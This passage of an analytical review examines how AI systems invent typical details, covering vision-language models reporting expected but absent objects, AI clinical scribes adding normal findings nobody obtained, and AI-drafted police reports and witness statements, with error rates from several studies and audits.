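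Grounding DINO, in the last row, detects objects and does not write text, so it does not predict how a sentence will continue, but its false reports increased more than those of any language model. One possible reason is that two similar photographs often contain things that look alike, so this method can also pick foils that resemble something in the picture. In an early version of the test, the researchers took a POPE question about a truck in a photograph of a cow and changed "truck" to "sheep". A sheep is more typical of a field than a truck is, but it also looks more like a cow. ORIC may therefore mix two errors, expecting an object and mistaking something else for it.

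The second half of ORIC tests the reverse error, in which models miss objects that are present but unexpected. GPT-4o received a list of the larger objects in each photograph, but not the photograph, and picked out which of the smaller objects would be unexpected there. The vision-language models then had to answer whether these unexpected objects were present, which they always were. Emu3 recognised 67.3% of randomly selected present objects, but only 48.8% of the unexpected ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 85.9% and 79.6%. In one picture of an office, GPT-4o found the computer mouse but missed a large train.

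That is nearly the opposite of what memory researchers found in people, who recalled and recognised the things that did not fit a room better than the things that did. The two findings are not strictly comparable, since the one about people concerns memory and the one about models concerns recognising objects in a picture. The unexpected objects in ORIC were also smaller than average, but size does not fully explain the result, because even among large objects GPT-4o recognised 94.9% in POPE and 87.4% in ORIC.

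A model can also get a perfect score on the questions about absent objects without using the pictures. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question in ORIC, so it never reported an absent object and never found a present one. The false-report rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the rate of correct detections.

GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.8% on POPE and 75.6% on ORIC, with 2,000 questions in each test. The drop was larger in a pilot with 50 POPE questions, where GPT-4o went from a perfect score to about 60% when the researchers replaced the objects with less convenient ones. However, the researchers wrote the replacement questions by hand to be difficult, so the pilot is a poor estimate of how much harder ORIC is than POPE.

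### Taking away the usual companion

An absent object can seem likely because of the whole scene or because of one particular thing in it. Causal-HalBench helps to separate these two causes. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse. Xu and colleagues would use an image generator to replace the keyboard with something that rarely appears near a laptop, such as a pizza, and leave everything else unchanged. They would then ask a model about the mouse in both versions. If the keyboard led the model to report a mouse, the model should report one less often in the edited version.

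Xu and colleagues made 1,387 such edits to 757 photographs and removed poor results by hand. The rate at which models falsely reported objects that usually appear with the replaced one fell from 24.8% to 14.6% for Kimi-VL-A3B and from 27.6% to 20.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. It fell by less than three percentage points for the other seven models, including GPT-4o (9.0% to 7.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (12.6% to 12.3%).

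Xu and colleagues take their results to confirm that these models are generally vulnerable to learned associations between objects. For invented companions, I think the numbers support a weaker claim, that one companion affects two of the nine models a good deal and the rest very little. This need not contradict ORIC, because a desk without its keyboard still looks like a desk, and the remaining scene may be enough to suggest a mouse.

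After the edits, models also missed between 6.8% and 29.3% of the newly inserted objects, and their recognition of the untouched objects fell by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points. Objects may well be harder to recognise in unfamiliar combinations, as ORIC also suggests. Flaws in the edited images could also explain the misses, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an image generator can produce an unconvincing pizza or blur the laptop beside it.

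### Familiar things with one detail changed

The typical detail can also be a number or a feature of something that is in the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) how many legs each animal had, using neutral questions that did not mention the usual number.

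On average, the five models gave the correct number of legs for the altered animals 2.12% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right, and GPT-4.1 did best at 9.52%. Of the wrong answers, 94.14% were the normal number of legs for the animal. All five models had answered every question about unaltered subjects correctly, but this is little evidence that they can count, because anyone can say how many legs a normal dog has without looking at the picture.

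Vision-language models have difficulty counting in general, but their errors here suggest more than just bad counting. A model that miscounts five legs should sometimes answer six or three, and these models nearly always answered four. People counted the same animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

Vo and colleagues found similar errors with other familiar things, including shoe and car logos with an extra element (6.13% correct), national flags with an extra or missing star or stripe (9.25%), and chessboards with one piece missing or replaced (26.25%). On average across all seven groups of tasks, the models were right 17.05% of the time and gave the expected wrong answer 75.70% of the time.

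A model's expectation can come from the picture itself. In one group of tasks, the researchers drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and asked about that cell. No model could have learned beforehand what these grids usually contain, yet accuracy was only 22.44%, and more than half of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

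The background also seems to matter. When Vo and colleagues removed it, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected wrong answers fell to 35.12%. They conclude that the background makes the usual answer more likely. But removing it also makes the remaining object easier to inspect, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

The models often failed to use visual information that they had encoded. Vo and colleagues trained a small classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it got the leg counts right 95.26% of the time, so the extra leg was usually not lost at that stage. Li, Zhou and colleagues found something similar for their covered objects. A classifier applied to a model's internal state near the end of its processing was right in 94.9% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the model's own answers. Although a classifier trained for a single question has an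 easier task than a model that must answer any question, these results show that the information was there.

Errors such as "four legs" replace something visible with what is usual, much as Bartlett's readers replaced canoes with boats, whereas an invented sink is an addition. In a description, either error gives the reader a typical detail that the picture does not support.

### Events in video

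There is less evidence about events. *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models deciding whether a video showed a normal or an abnormal event. It found that the models tend to rely on objects that usually accompany one kind of event, and make mistakes when such an object appears in a different context. For example, a model might report an assault when a video shows someone carrying a baseball bat home from a game.

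This is a wrong judgement about what kind of event the video shows, which is not quite the same as adding a typical step to a description. The counterpart to the story of John's visit to the doctor, which left out the examination, would be a film of a restaurant visit that shows nobody paying. Researchers could count how many descriptions include the payment, though this would need some care because a viewer may reasonably infer that the customers paid off screen.

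### Do larger and newer models still do this?

Larger models are not reliably better. In POPEv2, the false-report rate within the Qwen2-VL family rose from 5.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 22.2% for the 7-billion model and 35.8% for the 72-billion model. The first increase may partly reflect a greater readiness to answer "yes", since the 7-billion model also found more of the objects that were present. That readiness does not explain the second increase, because the 72-billion model found slightly fewer of the present objects than the 7-billion model did. Vo and colleagues likewise found that the larger open models they compared gave the usual but wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

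He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, reach a slightly different conclusion. They had GPT-5 list objects that would be expected in a photograph but were absent, used these lists to edit pictures so that they broke the usual combinations, and compared models of different designs. More parameters had only a limited effect on hallucinations, but larger and better-trained language components reduced the errors that come from co-occurrence. Size alone does not easily explain both this finding and the Qwen2-VL results, so the quality of the training probably matters more.

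The best models have since improved, at least on pictures of altered familiar things. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from the summer of 2025, still did about as badly as the five models in their main experiment, the best of which scored 20.25% overall. By October 21, 2026, the top score on their test was 83.6%, by ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro, according to AnotherWrapper's leaderboard (2026). The new score is a single total, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are still mostly the usual answer. The pictures have also been public since 2025, and a developer who trains a model on them, or on similar ones, could raise its score without making it any less likely to invent typical objects such as a sink.

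The published results on missing objects come from older models. Yang and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen models, and POPEv2 covers only open models up to Qwen2-VL. The proprietary models in ORIC and Causal-HalBench are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. None of these four papers includes a frontier model from 2026, so their rates are not reliable estimates for current systems. ORIC's comparison between absent objects that suit the scene and unrelated ones would be the most useful to repeat, because it needs no masks or image generator and directly tests whether models still falsely report typical objects more often.

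## Do models add typical findings to clinical notes?

AI scribes sometimes add typical findings to clinical notes, such as a normal examination result that nobody obtained. But much of what they invent is not typical, and the published error rates count both kinds together. Doctors already use these products widely. Abridge, one vendor, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

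### Why a note's headings invite completion

Gordon (2026), in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, describes how an AI scribe works in a family practice. A phone on the desk records the visit, and speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and tells the voices apart. A language model then turns the transcript into a note in the standard format for the specialty and type of visit.

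One common format for clinical notes is SOAP, short for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The subjective section contains what the patient reports, and the objective section contains what the clinician measures or finds on examination. The assessment is the clinician's judgement, and the plan covers tests, treatment and follow-up. Sometimes an outside body prescribes the headings. The scribe in *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* follows a healthcare accreditation board's rules, and its notes have headings for allergies, family history and physical examination findings, among others.

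The headings in a clinical note in effect list what a consultation usually contains. Someone captioning a photograph of a kitchen need not mention a sink, but a note with the heading "physical examination" has a place for findings even if the doctor did not examine the patient. Most notes have findings under that heading.

Prompts can add to the pressure on a model to invent findings. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) printed several of the prompts they used to have GPT-4 write notes. In one, they told it to include only what is in the transcript and to write "not mentioned" where information is missing, but also to "Always document if drug allergies are present or not". These instructions conflict if nobody brought up allergies, because the second calls for a yes or a no. Still, requiring an entry does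 not force a model to invent one. GPT-4 seems to have coped, since the final version of this prompt produced only three hallucinations in 25 notes.

Some models do add normal findings that are not in the notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a model that advises clinicians in African primary care based on their notes. In one response, the model stated that there were no signs of dehydration. The evaluators classed this as a contradiction of the clinician's note, but the note did not mention hydration, so the statement is better described as an unsupported typical detail. The evaluators found hallucinations of any kind in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%).

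A hospital group in Taiwan had a similar problem with software for nurses' handover notes. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, the model sometimes supplied an average body temperature that the record did not contain. If "average" means the mean of several readings, the model calculated the value rather than inventing a typical one. The developers told the model not to add values and had nurses check every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. The software now shows the recorded vital signs directly.

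### An audit of three commercial scribes

The most detailed evidence comes from the August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and had no product in the study.

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations, none with real patients. Of these, 57 were recordings from UK primary care in which real clinicians saw actors, 45 were simulated outpatient visits from the United States, and 40 were scripts they wrote themselves. In 30 of their scripts, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. This doesn't seem to have inflated the error rate, since only 18.3% of the notes on those scripts contained a confirmed failure, compared with 43.4% of the notes on the UK recordings.

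The three products, which the audit calls Scribes A, B and C, wrote 565 notes. (Scribe A wrote two for each consultation, using two templates.) Fox and colleagues then looked for errors as follows:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue.
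2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these candidates with the full transcript, under instructions to reject a candidate if they could defend the note at all.
3. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which the two disagreed.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one of the 618 findings that survived. Those findings correspond to about 265 distinct errors, because several searches could return the same one. This double counting does not affect the share of notes, but that share depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. Reviewers using a more lenient standard flagged nearly every note in a sample.

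Two clinicians checked some of the findings without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. One, who co-wrote the audit, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12. But they also accepted all 13 candidates the models had rejected, which Fox and colleagues had mixed in, so their agreement is less reassuring. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

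The 31.3% also includes errors other than invention. Additions make up 29.3% of the findings, omissions make up 23.1%, and a third of them are details that the scribe recorded wrongly, such as a dose.

### Which of these inventions are typical?

Fox and colleagues grouped their findings by type of mistake and did not assess how typical the false content was, so the last column below is based on their descriptions and examples.

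| Error | Findings | Consultations | Is the false content typical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | No |
| "Yesterday" and the like turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | No |
| Examination reported for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | The examination is, its findings often are not |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Sometimes |
| Invented or reversed details of a symptom | 28 | 12 | Sometimes |
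| Advice not given, or negative answers to questions not asked | 20 | 8 | Often |
| False denial of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | Often |

The last five rows contain 138 of the 618 findings, a little over a fifth. Not all of these are typical details, though other groups may contain a few that are. So invented typical details are probably a minority of the errors in these notes.

The 42 findings on remote consultations come from telephone calls and amount to about 13 distinct errors, all by Scribes B and C. As in the call about the rash, the scribes mostly moved the patient's own account under "examination" and added only the claim that a clinician had seen it. That claim is typical, unlike the details of one patient's rash. If nobody had mentioned the chest, "chest clear" would be typical both as a finding and as a claim that a clinician had examined the patient.

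Calculating a false-report rate from these ten consultations requires knowing how many of the 142 took place without an examination, and Fox and colleagues had no reliable record of that. If there were 20, the scribes reported an examination in half of them, and if there were 100, in a tenth. Labelling the transcripts to show whether an examination took place would settle this, and would be one of the easiest ways to get a false-report rate for a typical detail in clinical notes.

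Nearly every note identifies the patient, so it is typical to include a name and sex, but no particular name is typical. When the name was inaudible in one recording, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy. It also described a patient who had introduced himself as John Smith as a 32-year-old woman, an unlikely detail for someone with that name. Fox and colleagues interpret these errors as scribes filling in unknown information instead of marking it as unknown. Every confirmed identity error fits that description, but Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes correctly left a name out.

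Most of the calendar dates are converted from relative ones. For example, a patient says the pain started yesterday, and the note gives its onset as August 9, 2026. The scribe uses the day the researchers played the recording as the date of the visit, which would normally be correct in a clinic.

None of the three products had access to a patient's record, which would also supply the name and sex. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated their main result, the share of notes with a failure. It falls to 27.3% when they exclude the invented identities, and to 24.8% when they also exclude the dates. Neither figure predicts how the scribes would do in a clinic, because a record might not prevent all of these errors and could prevent others.

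When a scribe records a planned test as done, the test comes from the conversation. In one case, the patient still had to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with reception, but the note records that the clinic performed it that day. The model may have expected this, since clinics often do an ECG on the spot, or it may just have misread a plan as a report. The audit cannot distinguish the two. Advice and negative answers that nobody gave are closer to the invented "call back if the rash spreads", though even these often have a starting point in the transcript. In one consultation, the clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note lists this advice as given during the visit.

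A few errors made the note less typical. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin instead of the typical "no known allergies". The false allergy is more dangerous than the typical entry, since a doctor might withhold aspirin from somebody having a heart attack. Other errors look like mishearings, such as recording the skin cream Cetraben as cetirizine, an antihistamine.

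### Twenty products in Ontario

The clearest examples of invented normal findings come from a test of AI scribes by Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency. It gave the same two simulated recordings to every company that wanted to sell scribes to Ontario's healthcare providers, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments on the 20 approved products.

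Nine of the 20 had hallucinated. Some notes recorded "no masses found", although the recordings did not mention masses. This is a clear example of an invented typical detail, since most examinations for a mass find none. Other notes listed anxiety, or added blood tests or a therapy referral to the plan. The recordings did mention mental health problems, for which tests and a referral are plausible next steps.

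Again, another fault was more common than invention. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Nine in 20 is a share of products, so it is a poor measure of how often any one of them invents something. Each product was tested on two recordings, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained a hallucination. The true error rates may have been higher, because the companies produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have processed a recording several times. The tests also took place before the purchasing arrangement took effect in April 2025, so current versions may do better.

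All 20 products won approval despite these errors because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the evaluation and had no minimum score.

### Rates per sentence and per statement

Asgari and colleagues, who work for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, report a much lower figure. They had GPT-4 write notes on 25 of the UK recordings that Fox and colleagues later used, using each of 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination.

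This is closer to the audit's result than it seems, because hallucinations in a small percentage of sentences can be spread across a large percentage of notes. The 450 notes had about 29 sentences each, so a rate of 1.47% of sentences means an average of 0.42 hallucinations per note. If no note had more than one, 42% of notes would have contained a hallucination. The real share must be lower, because some notes had several.

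The average also combines very different results from the 18 set-ups. In one, GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. This set-up produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total for all the set-ups, while the best set-up produced three. The 1.47% therefore depends on which prompts Asgari and colleagues tried, and it comes from a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

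They classed 82 of the 191 hallucinations as fabrications and 56 as negations, in which the note typically denies something that was said. The rest concerned context or causes. Doctors judged that 84 of the 191 could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. These serious hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the notes. This fits the invented blood tests and referrals in Ontario, although a fabricated plan is not necessarily typical.

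The highest rate per statement comes from a tool that summarises existing records, not consultations. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, which Epic (2025), a large vendor of electronic health records, lists among its generative AI features. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their August 2026 preprint. The researchers collected 706 of the tool's summaries from a seven-hospital system and built an automatic detector that splits each summary into small factual statements and checks them. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

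Yesil Science treats every flagged statement as fabricated, which the evidence doesn't fully support. Physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of statements, but they checked only five summaries. If all of the disagreements were false alarms and the other summaries had the same share of them, the true rate would be nearer 9%. That would still be several times the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, although their rate counts sentences rather than short factual statements. The tool also used, on average, only 5.8% of each patient's notes. A summary based on so little of the record may well have more gaps to fill, but the 11.79% covers all kinds of unsupported content, so it doesn't show whether the tool filled those gaps with typical details.

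There is some evidence that models invent less when the prompt has no gaps. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no invented drugs, test results or trials in 135 model-written letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The prompts supplied the clinical facts that each letter needed. The researchers expect more errors with incomplete records, but they did not test this. They could do so by deleting those facts from half of the prompts.

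All these rates also depend on what counts as an invention. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported.

### Do physicians' notes contain fewer inventions?

A scribe's error rate means little to a clinic without the error rate of the notes it would replace, and Fox and colleagues had no notes by clinicians for comparison. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians' notes with those from a scribe made and sold by Suki. All of the paper's authors have ties to the company.

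In one study, Suki's AI scribe and a specialist physician each wrote a note for 97 real visits, recorded in October 2024 across five specialties. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing which was which. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

The physicians had not been at the visits and, like the scribe, worked from the recording and transcript. This makes the comparison fairer, because a doctor who had been in the room might correctly note a swollen ankle that nobody mentioned, and a reviewer with only the recording would count it as a hallucination. But the 20% is not the rate for notes that doctors write about their own patients. Those doctors remember the visit, though they may also record normal examination findings out of habit.

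Length may explain part of the gap. The raters found the AI notes more thorough (4.22 against 3.80 out of 5) but less succinct (3.72 against 4.40), so the AI notes probably contained more statements. Each rater gave a single yes-or-no answer for the whole note, and a longer note has more chances to get a "yes", just as a longer caption has more chances to mention an absent object. Fox and colleagues also argue that if a standard finds hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes, the result reflects the standard as much as the scribe. This is a good reason to distrust both percentages as absolute rates, but it does not explain the difference between them, since the same raters judged both kinds of note.

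Asgari and colleagues are more favourable to AI, concluding that their best prompts led to fewer errors than people make. They take the human rate from an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But different reviewers judged the two sets of notes, and Asgari and colleagues picked their best prompts after trying 18 set-ups on the same 25 consultations, so some of the advantage could disappear on new ones.

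Other comparisons are small. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, and the AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but higher for thoroughness. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared physicians' summaries of 100 hospital stays with summaries by a tool embedded in Epic's software. Senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The tool is probably out of date, since the patients were in hospital in December 2023 (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*).

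In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters identified 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They called only one of the AI's errors a hallucination. The AI had written that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control", which is a common reason. According to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient had tolerated the starting dose well. The blood test to check the patient's diabetes control had not yet been done.

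## Does the same happen in other documents, reports and logs?

Models also add typical details to police paperwork, and the notes that AI systems keep of past conversations can turn rumours and single events into plain facts. The published error rates do not separate typical inventions from other mistakes. The best-controlled test covers a slightly different problem, which is what a model does when its source gives a value that looks doubtful.

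### Implausible data

Suppose a database gives 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, which was fought near Prague in 1620. A model that has to put this entry into a sentence should write 2013, because its task is to report what is in the database. But its language prior, meaning the probabilities it would assign to the text without the source, favours 1620.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured how often such conflicts lead to errors. They split facts about Czech and Slovak topics into short entries, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They made false versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in made-up ones. Nine open models turned the true, false and fictional entries into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian,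 a language with about 25,000 speakers. The models produced more than 100,000 outputs, too many to score by hand, so an LLM judge (a language model instructed to assess another model's output) rated each from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the entries.

The effect was tiny. On the 912 items with all three versions, the judge, Kimi K3, gave average scores of 4.49 for true data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for false data. The gap between true and false data was 0.049 points, equivalent to losing one point on about one false item in twenty. An extra instruction to treat the entries as authoritative did not reduce the gap.

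When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same outputs, the gap was 0.177, three to four times as large as with Kimi. Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi more because its scores agreed better with people's. On 108 hand-scored outputs that were not used to tune the judge's instructions, agreement with the human scores was 0.711 for Kimi and 0.350 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

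Even Kimi's scores were biased towards true data: they were 0.35 points higher than the human annotators' scores when the data were true, but only 0.16 higher when the data were false. The difference is about four times the size of the effect. Subtracting it would not give a reliable estimate, because the hand-scored sample has far more difficult cases than the rest, but the real effect could well be zero. This is a general problem for research on typical details, since a judge with the same biases as the model it assesses may accept a wrong answer because it is typical.

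These results seem to conflict with those for the pictures of five-legged animals, where leading models nearly always gave the usual number of legs. This is probably because the false date was written out in the data, whereas a model has to work out the number of legs from a picture, and because Kochelka and colleagues deliberately chose obscure local facts. The best models could sort the entries into true, false and fictional only a little more than half the time, and the smallest did hardly better than chance, so they often had no strong expectation of a different value. White Mountain is better known than most of the facts in the test, and one model, Llama 4 Scout, wrote 1620 for it despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly.

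The test also never left a value out, so it provides little evidence of what models do when one is missing. It does show that models mostly copy what they are given, even when it is false.

### Forms and statements with something missing

A damaged document or an unanswered question on a form creates such a gap. Somebody transcribing an invoice with a torn corner can write "illegible" where the total should be, or add up the visible items and write the sum. Even if the sum is right, it has been calculated rather than transcribed. Filling the gap is more tempting on a form because there is a space for the answer, much like the examination heading in a clinical note.

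Some real examples come from police witness statements in England. Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool called ADA on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. An officer interviews the victim, software transcribes the call, and after two or three minutes a model produces a draft statement in the standard police format. The officer and the victim correct it together before the victim signs. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) gives several invented details from the developers' error log for the first version of the tool.

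One draft described somebody as "a woman of average height and brown hair", although the interview contained no description of her. Both details are typical. Another draft stated that the weather was clear on the days of the incidents and that nothing blocked the witness's view. Nobody had said so, but statements often cover these points because a court will want to know how well a witness could see.

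The details in the other examples are less clearly typical. A third draft described a man as tall and stocky, with a known history of violence. Violence is a common subject in statements about domestic abuse, but many of the men in those statements are neither tall nor stocky. A fourth draft put a threat at about 18:00, though the witness had given no time. Statements normally include the time of a threat, but no particular hour is typical. The invented patient names in clinical notes were similar.

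Walley and Glasspoole-Bird do not say how many drafts contained inventions, but they report that inventions became easier to prevent as the trial went on. ADA also left some details vague. In one pair of statements based on the same interview, the officer's version dates an assault to Sunday 18 February 2024, while ADA's gives only a Sunday morning.

An invented detail can make a weak case look strong enough to charge somebody, according to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), which examines how language models could affect cases in England and Wales. Clear weather and an unobstructed view would do this in a case that rests on an identification. An invented detail can also damage a strong case if the defence finds it. Calder and colleagues argue that even if the officer removes the detail in time, the draft should go on the list of unused material that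 the prosecution discloses, and the defence can then suggest that the witness first gave a different account. There is no consensus yet, they note, on how to treat intermediate drafts in general. In the Hertfordshire trial, officers had to disclose every version.

Calder and colleagues, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, both observe that noticing an addition depends partly on the memory of the people who were at the interview. Memory is a weak safeguard against typical details in particular, because people in the memory experiments often falsely remembered them. A witness who reads "the weather was clear" may well agree even if it wasn't. Checking the draft against the transcript would avoid this problem, but it takes time the software is supposed to save.

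### Police reports from body cameras

In December 2025, a draft report for the police in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. This is the best-known error in an AI-written police report, but it is not an invented typical detail. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the officer's body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Sims' *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into* reports that the tool was Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, and that the officer noticed the mistake before filing the report.

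The frog therefore came from the recording, and the model mistakenly treated a film as part of the incident. The error was easy to notice because it was so atypical. A crime drama in the background would have been more dangerous, because the model could have attributed a threat from the television to the suspect. That sentence would also have come from the recording, but it would have looked normal in a police report.

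*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives an example closer to an invented typical detail. It describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University that produced police reports with three kinds of AI technology. In one assault case, the input recorded that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but gave no reason. The report stated that the victim had refused to go. Refusal is a common reason and makes the sentence sound more complete, but it also suggests that the victim made a choice, perhaps because the injuries were slight. The model added a usual reason to a real event, much as in the AI-written summary that explained an increased dose of diabetes medication by "worsening control".

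*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a third case, from a test in Australia. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage the woman said that there had been no threats. The model may have added threats as a typical detail of a report about a hidden gun, or it may have dropped the "no". Running the same recording with the sentence about threats cut out would help to decide between the two, because any threats in the new report could not come from a dropped "no".

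Draft One works only from audio, so it has no visual record of a suspect's behaviour. It leaves bracketed placeholders where the officer should add observations, which is a sensible way to mark a gap. But a model can also fill a gap with behaviour typical of the situation. In *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, Dowd (2026), a retired police chief, warns supervisors about stock phrases such as "the subject was evasive". This is an opinion based on experience rather than data, and stock phrases are a poor test of who wrote something. Calder and colleagues note that statements by several officers at the same scene are often formulaic even without AI.

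### Why nobody can count the typical inventions in finished reports

The digital-rights group EFF examined Axon's Draft One in 2025 and found that it did not keep its first drafts. The original was lost once the officer had edited the text, copied it into the department's system and closed the window. An Axon product manager called this a deliberate choice, saying "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches".

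Without the draft, readers of a finished report cannot tell what the model invented. Suppose the report says that the suspect avoided eye contact, but nobody on the recording mentions this. The officer may have seen it and added it, as officers are supposed to do, or the model may have invented it and the officer left it in. The audio cannot show which happened, because it does not capture where anyone was looking. Inventions that the officer deleted do not appear in the finished report at all. A count based on finished reports could therefore be too high or too low.

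The remaining evidence is the errors that people remember and talk about, which tend to be absurd. The frog error made national news, but an officer who deletes "the subject was evasive" has no reason to tell a journalist about it. Anecdotes therefore probably make AI errors in police reports look stranger and easier to catch than they generally are.

Utah now requires AI-written police reports to carry a disclaimer and a certification that the officer checked them, EFF reports. California's law goes further and requires agencies to keep the first AI draft and a record of later changes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. While that law was still a bill before the legislature, EFF warned that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply. Researchers with access to the saved drafts and the recordings could then count how many typical details the model added and how many the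 officers removed.

Some departments use another safeguard, in which Draft One deliberately inserts errors for the officer to find. In a demonstration for police in Warren, Michigan, described in WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, it inserted a sentence giving the main suspect an alibi involving a time loop. An officer who deletes this sentence has at least looked at the draft, but could still have skimmed it and missed the claim that a victim "refused" transport. In an exercise at Carnegie Mellon, experienced officers correcting prewritten reports overlooked many errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI-generated text, so trained officers might do better.

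New trials may not provide the missing figures. Phoenix is testing Draft One from October to December 2026. The measures listed in ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) include overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing reports, but not the accuracy of the drafts.

### Lists of events from police video

Mustafa and Husain (2026) measured error rates for systems that also analyse the video. For *From Weapons to Events*, they collected 27 public recordings from British police body cameras, 118 minutes in total. Four systems listed the events in each recording and when they happened, choosing from 16 types such as handcuffing, Taser use and roadside searches. An LLM judge then checked each reported event against the video and sound.

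The judge found no adequate support for 13.6% of the events reported by the best system, which Mustafa and Husain built themselves. The figure was 14.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.7% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 29.5% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The judge agreed with people on 96 of 100 events. These rates cover more than invented events, because they also include events that were partly supported, uncertain or duplicates. Of the 25 events counted as unsupported in the hand-checked sample, only 15 were plainly unsupported.

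All 16 event types are things that police officers do or that happen when they deal with the public, so an unsupported event would usually look normal in a police record. It would not necessarily be typical of the particular incident, however. For example, Taser use is not typical of an arrest, although handcuffing is. Mustafa and Husain do not break down the unsupported events by type, which would be the first step towards a false-report rate. The next step would be to count how often a system reports handcuffs in recordings of arrests that show none. There may be too few such cases among the 27 recordings, many of which show unusually serious incidents.

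### Stored memories of conversations

In most of the examples so far, somebody could in principle check the source. This is harder with AI systems that keep a memory of earlier conversations, because they save short notes and later answer from those without seeing the original, like the people in the memory experiments.

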